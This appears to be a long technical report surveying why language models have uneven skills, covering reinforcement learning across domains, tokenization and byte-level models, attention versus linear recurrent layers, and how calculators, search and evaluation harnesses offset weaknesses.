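Yang and colleagues also trained models on science and mathematics in sequence, using the same practice problems in both orders. After practising science, the weaker domain, a model scored 38.3% on the science test. Further practice in mathematics lowered that to 25.4%, about what guessing would get, and the model scored 77.8% in mathematics. The opposite order gave better final scores in both domains, with 83.3% in mathematics and 40.8% in science, slightly above the score after science practice alone.

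Reinforcement learning can also damage abilities that the developer isn't testing. *Beyond Reasoning Gains* (2025) reports that rewarding only reasoning lowered the perception performance of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that accepts images, by 7%. It also finds that other open reasoning models often do worse than their base models on perception and robustness.

A model's profile can become more even when some of its skills get worse. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) compares models' single-step skills before and after RLVR. Llama and Gemma models improved a lot at skills they had been bad at but got worse at some they had mastered. Qwen models also improved at their weak skills, with much smaller losses. In the Llama and Gemma models, the spread may have narrowed partly because strong skills declined, and few users would consider that an improvement.

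A model can lose the ability to solve some problems even in the domain it is training on. *Learning to Solve, Forgetting to Retain* (2026) describes problems that a model solves at one stage of an RLVR run and fails later in the same run, so a rising average score can hide many problems the model no longer solves. Supervised fine-tuning appears to cause more forgetting than reinforcement learning. *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) cites an experiment that found this difference when both methods had taught the new task equally well.

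### Does mixing domains narrow the spread?

If training in one domain leaves other domains behind, a developer can include them all in the reward data. Yang and colleagues compared training on mathematics, science and logic together with training on one domain after another. The mixed model scored 80.4% in mathematics, 40.0% in science and 95.4% in logic. The best sequence, logic followed by mathematics and then science, scored 84.0%, 36.7% and 87.3% respectively. Mixing produced a higher average and raised the lowest score, but its range was wider, at 55 points against 51, because its gain over the sequence was larger in logic than in science.

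Cheng and colleagues also found that a model trained on all six domains did about as well on each domain's test as a model trained only on that domain, and sometimes better. This shows little interference between the domains, but the mixed model was trained on 18,000 problems and each single-domain model on 3,000. A developer with a fixed budget would have to give each domain fewer problems.

They then trained models of the same two sizes on all 92,000 GURU problems, which cover all six domains. The table compares their 7-billion-parameter model with two models that other researchers trained from the same base model, mainly on mathematics. Each figure is a plain average of the benchmark scores that Cheng and colleagues report for the domain.

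| Domain | GURU-7B (six domains) | Open-Reasoner-Zero 7B (mathematics) | SimpleRL 7B (mathematics) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 47.4% | 48.5% | 51.3% |
| Code | 56.4% | 40.4% | 38.1% |
| Science | 36.3% | 33.7% | 31.6% |
| Logic | 21.4% | 0.5% | 0.6% |
| Simulation | 49.5% | 46.8% | 40.4% |
| Tables | 51.3% | 43.3% | 41.0% |
| Range, in points | 35.0 | 48.0 | 50.7 |

The broadly trained model has a much narrower range and scores only one to four points lower in mathematics. The mathematics gap was larger at 32 billion parameters, where GURU scored about eight points below Open-Reasoner-Zero, though its range was 40 points compared with 67.

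Most of the improvement in logic comes from zebra puzzles, where GURU-7B scored 39.4% and the two mathematics models scored about 1%. The GURU data includes zebra puzzles, so training may have repaired this specific gap rather than improved the model's general ability to reason. GURU-7B scored only 3.3% on ARC-AGI, the other logic test. On both tests outside the six domains, it scored one to four points below General-Reasoner-7B, a model trained on questions from a range of academic subjects.

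The choice of problems within a domain also affects the gaps. Cheng and colleagues trained one model on mathematics problems of all difficulties and another mostly on hard ones. The second model scored 5.9 points higher on AIME but 9.2 points lower on HumanEval, a fairly easy programming test. Filtering the data to improve competition mathematics may therefore create a weakness elsewhere.

Other work also suggests that models can train on reward data from several domains together without much harm. *To Mix or To Merge* (2026) finds that mathematics, code and science improve one another, with little interference on tasks where a model uses tools. In *Vero* (2026), which covers questions about images, training on one type of task helped some types and hurt others, but mixing the types gave consistent gains. In Xu and Zheng's study, much of the balanced mixture's advantage in evenness also appeared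 during the short reinforcement learning stage. These findings do not show that every domain gains equally.

Ramesh and colleagues explain why training on a simple mixture of tasks can leave gaps. Standard training maximises the average reward, so a large gain on an easy task can make up for no gain on a hard one. Hard tasks also produce more groups in which every answer is wrong, and these groups contribute nothing to the update. Giving a weak task more weight therefore doesn't help much if most of its problems produce only wrong answers.

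Their method, MT-GRPO, deals with both problems. It raises the weight of tasks that have low rewards or are improving slowly, and draws enough problems from each task to keep the intended shares after useless groups have dropped out. An earlier version set the weights using only the reward. It gave almost all the weight to whichever task was worst, and very little to Countdown, an arithmetic game, after the first steps.

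In experiments with three and nine tasks, MT-GRPO raised accuracy on the worst task by 16 to 28 percentage points over standard GRPO and by 6 points over DAPO, a variant that already replaces groups of answers that provide no training signal. Average accuracy remained competitive. This is the best evidence that reward data can help weak domains catch up without lowering the average much. But the method can only adjust weights for tasks that the developer has included, so it can't correct weaknesses that nobody has noticed.

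### Can rewards reach tasks without a checkable answer?

No program can check whether advice is wise or an essay is interesting. Developers can instead use a reward model, which learns from people's choices between pairs of answers and then scores new ones. Comparisons with RLVR are usually hard to interpret because both the practice problems and the type of reward differ, but Yin and colleagues varied the two separately.

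The researchers trained Qwen3-4B-Base on one set of 5,000 prompts at a time: competition mathematics, web questions from many subjects, or ordinary chat requests. They scored responses to the mathematics and web questions with either a verifier, which compares the final answer with a known one, or a reward model, which is not given the known answer. AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard measure how often a judge model prefers the trained model's reply to one from an older version of GPT-4.

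| Practice prompts | Reward | Mathematics (MATH500) | Code (HumanEval) | Conversation (AlpacaEval 2) | Conversation (Arena-Hard) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 71.6% | 58.5% | 4.3% | 26.5% |
| Mathematics | Verifier | 79.8% | 82.9% | 29.9% | 64.2% |
| Mathematics | Reward model | 78.8% | 81.1% | 34.3% | 65.8% |
| Web questions | Verifier | 77.6% | 84.2% | 35.1% | 65.9% |
| Web questions | Reward model | 78.6% | 78.0% | 47.8% | 73.7% |
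| Half mathematics, half chat | Reward model | 78.6% | 81.1% | 54.0% | 76.6% |
| Chat | Reward model | 79.2% | 82.3% | 61.2% | 79.4% |

Training on chat requests improved mathematics about as much as training on mathematics did, although only 4.4% of the requests were about mathematics or statistics. Training on mathematics also improved conversation, but the resulting AlpacaEval score was only about half the score from chat training. Scores rose in every domain in all these runs. It is unclear whether the gap between mathematics and conversation narrowed, because mathematics was scored by the percentage of correct answers and conversation by the percentage of wins against GPT-4, and these are not on the same scale.

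Some of the conversational gain from mathematics practice probably came from keeping replies within the length limit. The untrained model hit that limit on about a quarter of its Arena-Hard replies, compared with only 3% after mathematics practice. When Yin and colleagues repeated the experiment on a Llama model that could already follow instructions, mathematics practice with a verifier raised the Arena-Hard score only from 26.0% to 27.2%, while chat practice with a reward model raised it to 45.9%. This supports Karpathy's prediction that tasks without their own reward lag behind. It also suggests that the reward doesn't have to come from a strict check.

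The size of the conversational gain depends on the judge. With Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash as the judge, the chat-trained Qwen model's lead over the mathematics-trained one on AlpacaEval shrank from 31 points to 13. The order of the models stayed the same, and the lead on Arena-Hard remained after correcting for length and formatting. But both judges are AI models, and Yin and colleagues did not ask people to compare the replies.

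Other researchers combine several kinds of reward. *Vero* uses exact or numerical checks for some answers and a model judge for others, and this combination worked better across its tasks than a standard mathematics checker. Another approach gives the judge a rubric, a set of criteria for a good answer. *Can Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning Generalize Across Diverse Domains?* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) lists several papers from 2025 that do this. OpenAI was rumoured to be working on a "universal verifier" for every domain, but The Decoder's *LLMs crush coding and math but choke on casual questions* reported in April 2026 that nothing concrete had appeared.

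Training with a reward for conversation may still not address the weaknesses that Mollick found in Fable 5.2, such as writing a 182-page research paper. Yin and colleagues' chat-trained model wrote AlpacaEval replies with a median length of 729 tokens, compared with 434 to 440 for the models trained with a verifier. To teach a model when to stop, a developer would need a judge that penalizes overlong work and to test it on projects that take days rather than on single replies.

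## Which weaknesses come from the architecture, and does redesign remove them?

Nearly all the language models in the experiments on data and rewards are Transformers that read text as tokens. If that design causes a weakness, those models will share it, whatever data their developers choose. To find such weaknesses, researchers have to change the design and keep everything else the same.

### What a fair comparison needs

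A fair comparison gives two designs the same training data, number of parameters and compute, and reports each skill separately. These conditions can conflict, for example when one model reads text as tokens and the other reads it as bytes, the units in which computers store text. An English letter takes up one byte, and the tokenizer used for comparison in *Byte Language Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) averages about 4.6 bytes per token. A byte-level model with the same number of parameters therefore needs several times as much compute to read the same text. To use equal compute, it must be smaller or train on less text.

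Chance can also hide a real difference between designs or create a false one. Allen-Zhu (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained models with 1.3 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, a typical size for academic research. Changing only the random seed moved scores by up to 4 points on some ordinary benchmarks, so a new design that gains 2 points at this size may be no better. The models also did no better than guessing on simple two-step questions, so those questions can't show which design is better at this size.

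Scoring needs as much care as training. *Byte Patches versus BPE at Matched Data* (2026) describes two models with 350 million parameters, one reading groups of four bytes and the other reading tokens, that trained on the same documents in the same order. The paper still lists several evaluation errors that each changed a headline number.

### Tokens hide letters

Suppose a tokenizer splits "strawberry" into "str", "aw" and "berry". The model receives three index numbers, such as 496, 675 and 15717, instead of the letters. To count the r's, it must have learned that the first token contains one r, the second none and the third two, and must then add these counts.

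Tokens make counting letters harder but not impossible. As *Understanding LLM Failures* (2026) points out, a letter's count in a word is the sum of its counts in the word's tokens. A vocabulary has a finite number of tokens, so a model could in principle store the count of every letter in every token. But these counts are hard to learn from ordinary text, which rarely spells words out.

Small open models count letters poorly. In *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), models from the Llama 3.2, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2 families had an accuracy of about 33%, roughly the same as random guessing. The Gemma and Qwen models mostly answered "1", whatever the word. *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (2026) reports that the leading chatbots of late 2025 could count the r's in "strawberry" but still made mistakes when the question changed slightly. Gemini failed when the question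 misspelled the word with an extra r and added a remark in brackets. The paper also presents evidence that developers trained recent models on the strawberry question itself, which would have corrected that answer without teaching the models to count letters.

The obvious redesign is to let the model read letters. *Byte Latent Transformer* (Pagnoni, Pasunuru and colleagues, 2024) describes a model that reads bytes and groups them into patches. A small model estimates how uncertain the next byte is, and a new patch starts wherever the uncertainty is high. After "Who composed the Magic Flute?", for example, the first letter of the answer is hard to predict, but the rest of "Mozart" is easy. A small encoder turns each patch into a vector, a large Transformer processes the vectors, and a small decoder turns the result back into bytes. Because the large Transformer runs only once per patch, most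 of the compute goes to the parts of the text that are hard to predict.

Pagnoni and colleagues compared an eight-billion-parameter version with a token-based Llama 3 model that had the same training compute. The average score on seven ordinary benchmarks was 60.0% for the Llama 3 model and 61.1% for the other. On CUTE, which tests spelling and the editing of letters and words, the score rose from 27.5% to 54.1%. Two of CUTE's word-level scores fell, from 75.5% to 56.1% for deleting a word and from 33.5% to 31.2% for inserting one.

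Some of the improvement on CUTE looks too large. The Llama model scored 1.1% at spelling out words, while a token-based model of similar size in *From Bytes to Ideas* (2025) scored 91.5%. The Llama model also scored 0% when asked whether a word contains a given letter, where guessing would get 50%, so it was probably failing to answer in the expected form.

The differences in *From Bytes to Ideas* are smaller. Its byte-level model beat the token-based one on six of eight letter tasks, by at most 11 points, and lost on five of six word tasks. On replacing one word with another, it scored 21.2% and the token-based model scored 37.5%. On this evidence, switching from tokens to bytes reduces the weakness on letter tasks but introduces one on word tasks.

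### Is it the letters or the practice?

H-Net, another byte-level design, learns where to divide the text while it learns to predict it. A routing module estimates whether each byte begins a new chunk (*Adaptive Targeted Dynamic Chunking for Tokenization-Free Hierarchical Model*, 2026), and the main network then processes the shorter sequence of chunks. Hwang and Wang (2025), in *Dynamic Chunking for End-to-End Hierarchical Sequence Modeling*, report that H-Net beat a token-based Transformer with the same data and compute. On DNA, which has no words for a tokenizer to find, H-Net used its data nearly four times as efficiently.

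But a model that can read letters doesn't automatically spell well. *Bolmo* (Minixhofer, Murray and colleagues, 2025) tested two H-Net models on CUTE, where the models scored 17.4% and 24.2%. OLMo 2 1B, a token-based model of about the same size, scored 27.5%. OLMo 2 may have trained on more text, so the comparison isn't a fair test of the design, but it shows that a token-based model can overcome the disadvantage.

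Minixhofer and colleagues then separated the effect of the design from that of the data. They converted Olmo 3, a token-based model with seven billion parameters, into a byte-level model called Bolmo. The training data for the conversion included exercises similar to CUTE's, but none of its test questions. Olmo 3 scored 56.9% on CUTE, and Bolmo scored 78.6%. The original Olmo 3 reached 72.9% after the same amount of extra training on the same data. About 16 of the 22 points therefore came from the data and 6 from reading bytes.

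Bolmo averaged 48.9% in mathematics, down from 55.3% for Olmo 3. Minixhofer and colleagues attribute most losses like this to continued training in general, since it also lowered the token-based version's scores. The exercises made up only 0.04% of the data, and *Toppling the Hierarchy in Byte-level Language Modeling* (2026) suggests that this is why Bolmo didn't do even better.

Wang and colleagues built a token-based and a byte-level model at each of five sizes, trained each pair on about the same amount of text, and fine-tuned them on data that included CUTE-style exercises in editing letters and words. The table shows the results for the largest models, with three billion parameters.

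| Task | Tokens: letters in ordinary words | Tokens: letters in random strings | Tokens: whole words in a sentence | Bytes: lowest of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swap | 18.0% | 89.5% | 98.8% | 99.5% |
| Insert | 31.5% | 95.1% | 98.7% | 99.8% |
| Substitute | 32.0% | 94.8% | 99.4% | 99.8% |
| Delete | 41.1% | 99.0% | 98.1% | 99.7% |

The token-based model had learned how to swap two letters, since it could do so in a random string, but it usually failed with an ordinary word. This is probably because a tokenizer has to split a string like "bdj" into very short pieces, which makes the individual letters easier to identify, but often stores a familiar word as a single token. Since the same model was tested on both, this contrast is the best evidence that tokens themselves cause part of the weakness.

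The results also suggest that earlier byte-level models' weakness with words can be fixed. After training, the byte-level model edited whole words at least as well as the token-based one. It was also better at reading text in images, scoring 42.4% on OCRBench against the token-based model's 34.7%.

Reading bytes doesn't solve every problem with counting. In *CharBench* (2025), accuracy depended more on how many times a letter occurred than on how the tokenizer had split the word. In *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon* (2026), models counted the items in a list more accurately when the items were random strings, even though these took up about four times as many tokens. Part of the difficulty must therefore come from keeping count.

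The main drawback of reading bytes is that it takes more compute. Wang and colleagues' byte-level models predicted text better than token-based models with the same number of parameters, but worse than those trained with the same compute. *The Efficiency Gap in Byte Modeling* (2026), however, finds that the two kinds of model become about equally efficient as compute grows. *Decoupling the Benefits of Subword Tokenization for Language Model Training* (2026) traces the advantage of tokens to several effects, including that token-based models process more text in the same time and that token boundaries often match meaningful parts of words. According to Minixhofer and colleagues, every leading language model still used tokens as of December 2025.

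### Positions and long numbers

Attention, the part of a Transformer that lets each token use information from earlier ones, compares tokens mainly by content. Most designs therefore add information about each token's position. Many recent models use rotary embeddings, which make attention depend on the distance between two tokens.

To add two numbers, a model has to match ones with ones and tens with tens. Distance between tokens is an awkward guide for this because it changes with the length of the second number. If each digit is a token, the ones digits are four positions apart in "4827+156" and six apart in "4827+61563", always one more than the length of the second number. A model trained only on numbers of up to 20 digits has never had to match ones digits more than 21 positions apart, so one would expect it to fail on longer numbers.

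*Transformers Can Do Arithmetic with the Right Embeddings* (2024) proposes a remedy called Abacus embeddings, which label each digit with its place in its own number. If numbers are written with the ones digit first, every ones digit gets the same label, however long the numbers are. With these labels, models trained on numbers of up to 20 digits were more accurate on longer sums. The labels apply only to numbers, so a general-purpose model still needs another way to encode position in the rest of its text. In the paper's tests, Abacus embeddings worked together with rotary embeddings, and even better with a method called FIRE.

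Models also make arithmetic mistakes for reasons other than length. Allen-Zhu cites the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3, which got 452,352 + 547,647 wrong. The numbers have only six digits, and the sum requires no carrying because every column adds up to nine. Allen-Zhu blames such errors on too little practice, and would leave large sums to a calculator or program anyway.

Changing how a model handles token positions can also have side effects. Allen-Zhu found that ALiBi, a method meant to help models with texts longer than those in training, made the models worse on shorter texts.

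### Attention recalls, recurrent layers compress

An attention layer stores two vectors for each token, a key to find it by and a value to return. To retrieve information from earlier in the text, the layer compares a query vector with every stored key. The whole text stays available, but each new token takes more computation as the text grows.

Recurrent layers, including the related state-space layers, keep a memory of fixed size instead. In gated linear attention, one of the simplest designs, the memory is a matrix S that changes with each token *t*:

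Sₜ = Sₜ₋₁ · Diag(αₜ) + vₜkₜᵀ

Here k and v are the new token's key and value, and α sets how much of the old memory to keep. The layer reads the memory by multiplying it by a query q. If the memory holds two tokens and has forgotten nothing, the result is

S·q = v₁(k₁·q) + v₂(k₂·q)

If q matches the first key perfectly and doesn't overlap with the second, the layer returns exactly v₁. But if q also overlaps with the second key by 0.3, the layer returns v₁ + 0.3·v₂. As more tokens enter the memory, more values can get mixed in this way, so models built from such layers, often called linear models, should be worse at recalling exact details from a text. Earlier mathematical work had proved that a fixed-size memory limits how much a model can copy, and experiments had found that such models were poor at looking up numbers in a phone book.

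A later part of the same series, *Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu, 2026), tests this prediction on a much larger scale. Allen-Zhu trained 64 models from scratch, with 1.3 to 8 billion parameters, on one or two trillion tokens of the same data. Some were Transformers, and the rest were linear models from three families: gated linear attention, Gated DeltaNet and Mamba2. Each design was trained at its two or three best learning rates.

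In the simple recall test, the model reads five sentences that each give a person's year of birth, separated by unrelated Wikipedia text, and must then give one of the years. The next table shows the range of results for the eight-billion-parameter models. In JRT, the model answers questions about a supplied passage, and BabiLong hides short stories in irrelevant text.

| Test | Transformers | Linear models |
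|---|---|---|
| Average of 13 knowledge and common-sense benchmarks | 66.9% to 67.7% | 67.2% to 68.2% |
| JRT | 64.7% to 64.8% | 60.4% to 62.1% |
| BabiLong | 51.3% to 55.3% | 39.2% to 44.8% |
| Birth years, no unrelated text | At least 99.1% | At least 99.1% |
| Birth years, 500 tokens of unrelated text | At least 99.5% | 94.9% to 98.2% |
| Birth years, 2,000 tokens | Above 97% | At most 68.2% |
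| Birth years, 4,000 tokens | Up to 94.6% | Up to 50.2% |

A developer who looked only at the first row would choose a linear model. The benchmarks in that row mostly test what a model has stored in its weights, so failing to find something in the text barely lowers a model's score. A popular recall test also misses this weakness, because the sentence it hides, about a "magic number", stands out from the surrounding text. At 500 tokens, every model scored over 99% on that test.

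The fixed memory is large enough for the task. In the largest linear models, each layer's memory holds about a million numbers, far more than five names and years need. The training also favoured the linear models in some ways, since they received more updates and the smaller ones trained on longer texts than the Transformers did. Allen-Zhu concludes that linear models can store the information but are slow to learn to retrieve it, and doesn't rule out that much longer training would fix this.

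There is less evidence on state tracking, which means keeping up with something that changes, such as an object's location after several moves. Some BabiLong questions test this, as when Charlie picks up a bottle and walks to the balcony, and the model has to say where the bottle is. Linear models score lower on BabiLong overall, but its questions also require finding the relevant sentences, so the scores don't show whether the models are worse at tracking or only at recall.

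### What repairs recall?

Many recent models are hybrids, which combine attention with recurrent layers. Alibaba's Qwen3.5, from February 2026, has three recurrent layers (Gated DeltaNet) for each attention layer. Allen-Zhu cites earlier work in which adding attention to Mamba2 models improved their phone-book lookups. Developers usually describe the recurrent layers as a way to save compute on long texts. Allen-Zhu suggests a different role for them, handling stored knowledge and very short stretches of text while attention retrieves details from further back. None of the 64 models is a hybrid, so they provide no direct test of this.

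Canon layers, a smaller change that Allen-Zhu introduced in 2025, helped both kinds of model. They add to each token's vector a learned weighted sum of that vector and those of the three tokens before it. Transformers otherwise get information about neighbouring tokens only through attention, which is an inefficient way to identify the previous word. Canon layers increase the number of parameters by less than 0.2%. In the largest Transformers, they cut the training needed to reach a given score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, by about 30%.

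The Transformers with Canon layers also used rotary embeddings on only a quarter of the usual dimensions. Together, the two changes raised recall at 4,000 tokens from 39.8% to 93.1% in the smallest models. At 5,000 tokens, longer than any text in training, ordinary Transformers scored at most 2.6%, while the redesigned ones scored between 26.7% and 70.2%. The redesign repaired much of the weakness in recall, but it isn't clear how much each change contributed.

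Canon layers also changed which linear model looked best. Without them, Gated DeltaNet had a higher benchmark average than gated linear attention at every size. With them, the two were within 0.3 points. Gated DeltaNet has the more elaborate memory, which corrects what it already holds for a key, while gated linear attention only adds the new value. This extra machinery may have helped mainly by mixing neighbouring tokens, in which case a comparison without Canon layers would lead researchers to attribute the gain to the wrong part of the design.

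### One profile for another

Ordinary training text mixes many skills, which makes it hard to tell what a design is good at. In the 2025 study, Allen-Zhu therefore trained small models on five artificial tasks, each meant to isolate one skill. All the designs had Canon layers, and the models had to answer without writing out intermediate steps.

| Skill | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning depth | Follow a chain of links given in random order | Transformers followed two to four times as many links |
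| Reasoning breadth | List everything that an item depends on | About equal, but Mamba2 was worse |
| Stored knowledge | Learn facts from invented biographies | Linear models stored about 40% more per parameter |
| Use of stored knowledge | Work out nested sums in one go | About equal, but gated linear attention was worse |
| Language structure | Handle an artificial grammar | Transformers with rotary embeddings did best |

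The choice between a Transformer and a linear model therefore affects which capabilities are strong and which are weak. A developer who switches from one to the other to fix a weakness should expect to introduce a new one.

Small errors in recall explain the difference in reasoning depth. A model that finds the next link correctly 95% of the time will follow four links correctly 81% of the time, but 16 links only 44% of the time. At 99.9% per link, it would follow 16 links correctly 98% of the time. In the experiments, linear models struggled to reach 99% on even one or two links, while Transformers quickly became almost perfect. Memory size was again not the limit. In one version of the task, the facts took up less than 1,700 bits, and each Mamba2 model had about 1.2 million numbers to store them in.

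### More passes or more experts

An ordinary Transformer applies each of its layers once. A looped model runs the same stack of layers several times, so it does more computation without storing more weights. This should help with problems with many steps but add little capacity to store facts.

Wang and colleagues' experiment with looping doesn't settle whether this is true. They ran token-based models through their layers four times, which closed most of the gap in prediction loss between them and the byte-level models. The looped models also outperformed the byte-level ones on average across 21 question-answering tasks. But these tasks mix general knowledge with questions about a passage, so the average doesn't show whether reasoning improved more than recall of facts. The result suggests that much of the byte-level models' general advantage came from their extra compute, but the table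 above links their advantage at editing letters to what the model receives as input.

A mixture-of-experts model has many blocks of weights, called experts, in each layer, and a router chooses a few of them for each token. In Wang and colleagues' version, each token uses 8 of 64 experts, plus one expert that all tokens share. A model that uses about one billion parameters per token therefore has more than five billion in total. This should provide a lot of room for knowledge with little extra compute.

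But room for knowledge is useful only if the model fills it. In Allen-Zhu's biography task, where each biography appeared 100 times in training, a model with 32 experts could learn only a tenth as much as an ordinary one. Canon layers recovered at least half of the loss. Since 100 appearances represent rare knowledge, a mixture-of-experts model might know common facts very well and rare ones badly. The experiment tests only stored facts, so it doesn't show how the experts affect reasoning.

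Changing to experts can also improve one skill while weakening another. In Wang and colleagues' byte-level models with one billion parameters in use, it lowered the score on TextVQA, which tests reading text in images, from 52.4% to 42.5%. It raised the score on MMBench, a broader test of image understanding, from 31.0% to 38.6%. Both scores rose at the next size up, so the TextVQA drop may have been due to chance in one training run.

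### How much of the profile does the design explain?

Allen-Zhu's large models were trained on the same data, so comparing them gives a rough estimate of architecture's effect. Among the models with eight billion parameters, the best and worst designs differed by only 1.3 points on the benchmark average, but the best Transformer was 44 points ahead of the best linear model at recalling a birth year after 4,000 tokens.

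Changing the data can move the average score more than changing the architecture. Allen-Zhu cites an Nvidia comparison of models with the same size and training budget. Those trained on the data Allen-Zhu also used scored 3 points higher on average than those trained on one rival collection of web text, and 7 points higher than those trained on another. The averages cover somewhat different benchmarks, so the comparison is rough.

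Some weaknesses remained in every design tested. In one of Allen-Zhu's tests, three sentences give people's birth years, and three more each say that another person was born in the same year as one of them. The model has to give the birth year of one of these other people, and guessing would be right 33% of the time. Even with no unrelated text, every design scored within 5 points of guessing except the largest Transformers, which scored about 50%, and hybrids did not become reliable either.

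Models seem to lack practice at following several links. Small Transformers with Canon layers learned to do this quickly when their training data contained many examples, so Allen-Zhu recommends including such examples early in pretraining. The same examples did not make linear models reliable, so their design still limited what they could learn from the data. Linear models would need changes to both design and training data to follow several links reliably.

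The models in these tests came straight from pretraining and had to answer immediately. A chatbot that writes out its reasoning can find the linked person first and then look up the year, which splits the two-step question into two simple ones. So the results don't show that current chatbots would fail the question. But writing out the steps doesn't help if the model can't reliably find each fact in the text.

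### Do different models make the same mistakes?

If training data explains most of a model's capability profile, models with different designs but similar data should fail on the same questions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measures how often two models pick the same wrong answer to a multiple-choice question that both get wrong. Agreement was higher between accurate models, and between models that shared a developer or base architecture. The paper concludes that models' errors are becoming more alike as the models improve.

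Shared data is a plausible explanation for models agreeing on wrong answers, since developers draw on much of the same public web. But models can also agree for other reasons. Suppose two unrelated models, with no training documents in common, both miss a question that has three wrong options. If they choose among those options at random, they will pick the same one a third of the time. If one option is tempting, and each model picks it 60% of the time and each of the others 20% of the time, they will agree 44% of the time (0.6² + 0.2² + 0.2²).

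Faulty questions have a similar effect, because two models that both give the right answer will count as making the same error if the official answer is wrong. This could also explain part of the higher agreement between accurate models, since faulty and misleading questions make up a larger share of their errors. The measure in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* corrects for how often models are right, but the paper acknowledges that the measure treats all wrong answers alike and that some questions are harder than others.

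The higher agreement between models with the same base architecture doesn't isolate the effect of design, because such models often come from the same developer or the same earlier model and so share data too. Conversely, errors shared by models from different developers could come from their common design, since most of these models are token-based Transformers. Tokenization can cause all of them to miscount letters, for example, even if their training data is entirely different.

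Allen-Zhu's models allow a limited comparison of different designs trained on the same data. With Canon layers, gated linear attention and Gated DeltaNet had almost identical training curves, down to the small rises and falls. Much of this similarity may only mean that the same batches of text were hard for both models to predict. It is more informative that their MMLU scores also changed in much the same way during training. However, the two designs are closely related, and similar scores don't show that the models got the same questions wrong.

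A proper test would train several designs on each of several data collections and compare their answers question by question. If errors came mostly from the data, two different designs trained on the same collection would share more wrong answers than two copies of one design trained on different collections. Researchers would need to use questions with reliable answers and score skills on which the designs are known to differ, such as spelling and recall, separately.

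## Can tools and combinations of models make up for a model's weak spots?

A developer who can't train a weakness out of a model can sometimes work around it. For example, a model that is bad at long multiplication can pass the numbers to a calculator. The combined system then has a more even capability profile than the model alone, although the model's weights haven't changed. Search engines, other models and monitors that check an agent's actions can also compensate for weaknesses in this way.

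A good tool is not enough, because the model also has to use it. Suppose a model gets 5% of long multiplications right alone and 99% with a calculator, and calls the calculator on a share c of the problems, chosen at random. Its score is

0.05 · (1 − c) + 0.99 · c

This is 99% if the model always calls the calculator, but only about 61% if it does so 60% of the time.

### Code for arithmetic and counting

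*Improved Accuracy Scaling with Problem Complexity in LLM Arithmetic Reasoning* (2026) compares training a model to solve arithmetic problems by reasoning in words, by writing a Python program, and by writing a program in Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check. When the model reasoned in words, accuracy fell from 69% on problems with two operations to 11% on problems with six. If each operation had the same independent chance of going wrong, accuracy on the six-operation problems would have been about 33%, so the number of steps alone doesn't explain the drop. When the model wrote a program in either language, accuracy stayed at 86% or above.

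Code also helps with counting. *Seeing vs. Counting* (2026) tested models on counting structures in diagrams, such as the ways to connect all the points of a grid without forming a loop. When the main model could write and run code, it solved 93% of 392 problems from a picture and 96% from a text description. For some counts, it switched to faster algorithms as the grids grew. The model could evidently choose suitable methods but needed to run code to carry them out.

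Some models can't even use a calculator. *To Call or Not to Call* (Wu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested models on squaring numbers of up to 40 digits. OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B got 99% right when it could call a calculator freely, but only 30% when it could call one on just a fifth of the problems. Meta's much smaller Llama 3.2 3B got none of the 1,000 problems right, with or without the calculator. On easier multiplications, using the calculator corrected none of Llama's mistakes and led it to give wrong answers to 166 problems it had solved alone.

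### Search for missing facts

A search engine can supply facts that a model's training data covered poorly or not at all. Wu and colleagues found that web search raised GPT-OSS-120B's accuracy on 314 factual questions from 38% to 76%. Across six open models, scores ranged from 17% to 44% without search and from 62% to 76% with it. Llama 3.2 3B, the model that failed with the calculator, gained 48 points with search, so a model's ability to use tools can vary from one tool to another.

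Searching can also make answers worse. On another set of questions, taken from real users' requests, GPT-OSS-120B's score fell from 0.53 to 0.45 when it had to search every time. In a third test, models described people and things that users had mentioned to a chatbot. Search improved 44% of GPT-OSS-120B's descriptions that needed improvement but made 32% of the already accurate ones worse.

A model therefore has to recognise when it needs help. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 0.85 on the descriptions without search and also 0.85 when it could decide whether to search, which it did in 32% of cases. Choosing the better of its answers with and without search in hindsight would have given 0.94, with searches in 39% of cases. So GPT-5.5 searched about often enough, but in the wrong cases. The 0.94 is somewhat inflated because the model's answers vary from run to run, and the better of two answers scores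 higher partly by luck.

Wu and colleagues also trained a small classifier to predict from a model's internal activity whether it needed help. For most of the open models, the classifier was more accurate than asking the model. Letting the classifier decide when to search raised GPT-OSS-120B's score on the descriptions from 0.72 to 0.76, but searching every time gave the same score. Predicting whether a search would help was harder, since that depends on what the search engine returns.

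### What the harness reveals about a weakness

A harness can change a model's score without giving it any new information about the task. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from September 2026, compares two harnesses on the puzzle games described earlier. With the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses OpenAI's context management, which retains reasoning and condenses histories, as in the company's earlier test of GPT-5.6 Sol.

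| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter | Difference, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 |

Astra's best scores were 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter. These come from different effort settings, but the Provider Adapter was at least 35 points ahead at every setting. It also cost less, at about $17,000 to $23,000 per run compared with $26,000 to $50,000 for the Standard harness. Astra can clearly work out the rules of these games and plan its moves, but with the Standard harness it seems to lose track of what it has already worked out.

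Whether this is a weakness of the model depends partly on how one defines weakness. ARC Prize believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games with only its own notes. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the company trains its models with their earlier reasoning available, so a harness that discards it puts them in an unfamiliar situation. The people who set the human baseline could also remember their earlier thoughts. The weakness hardly matters to a user whose software keeps the reasoning, but it might still matter when one agent hands a task to another and passes on only written notes.

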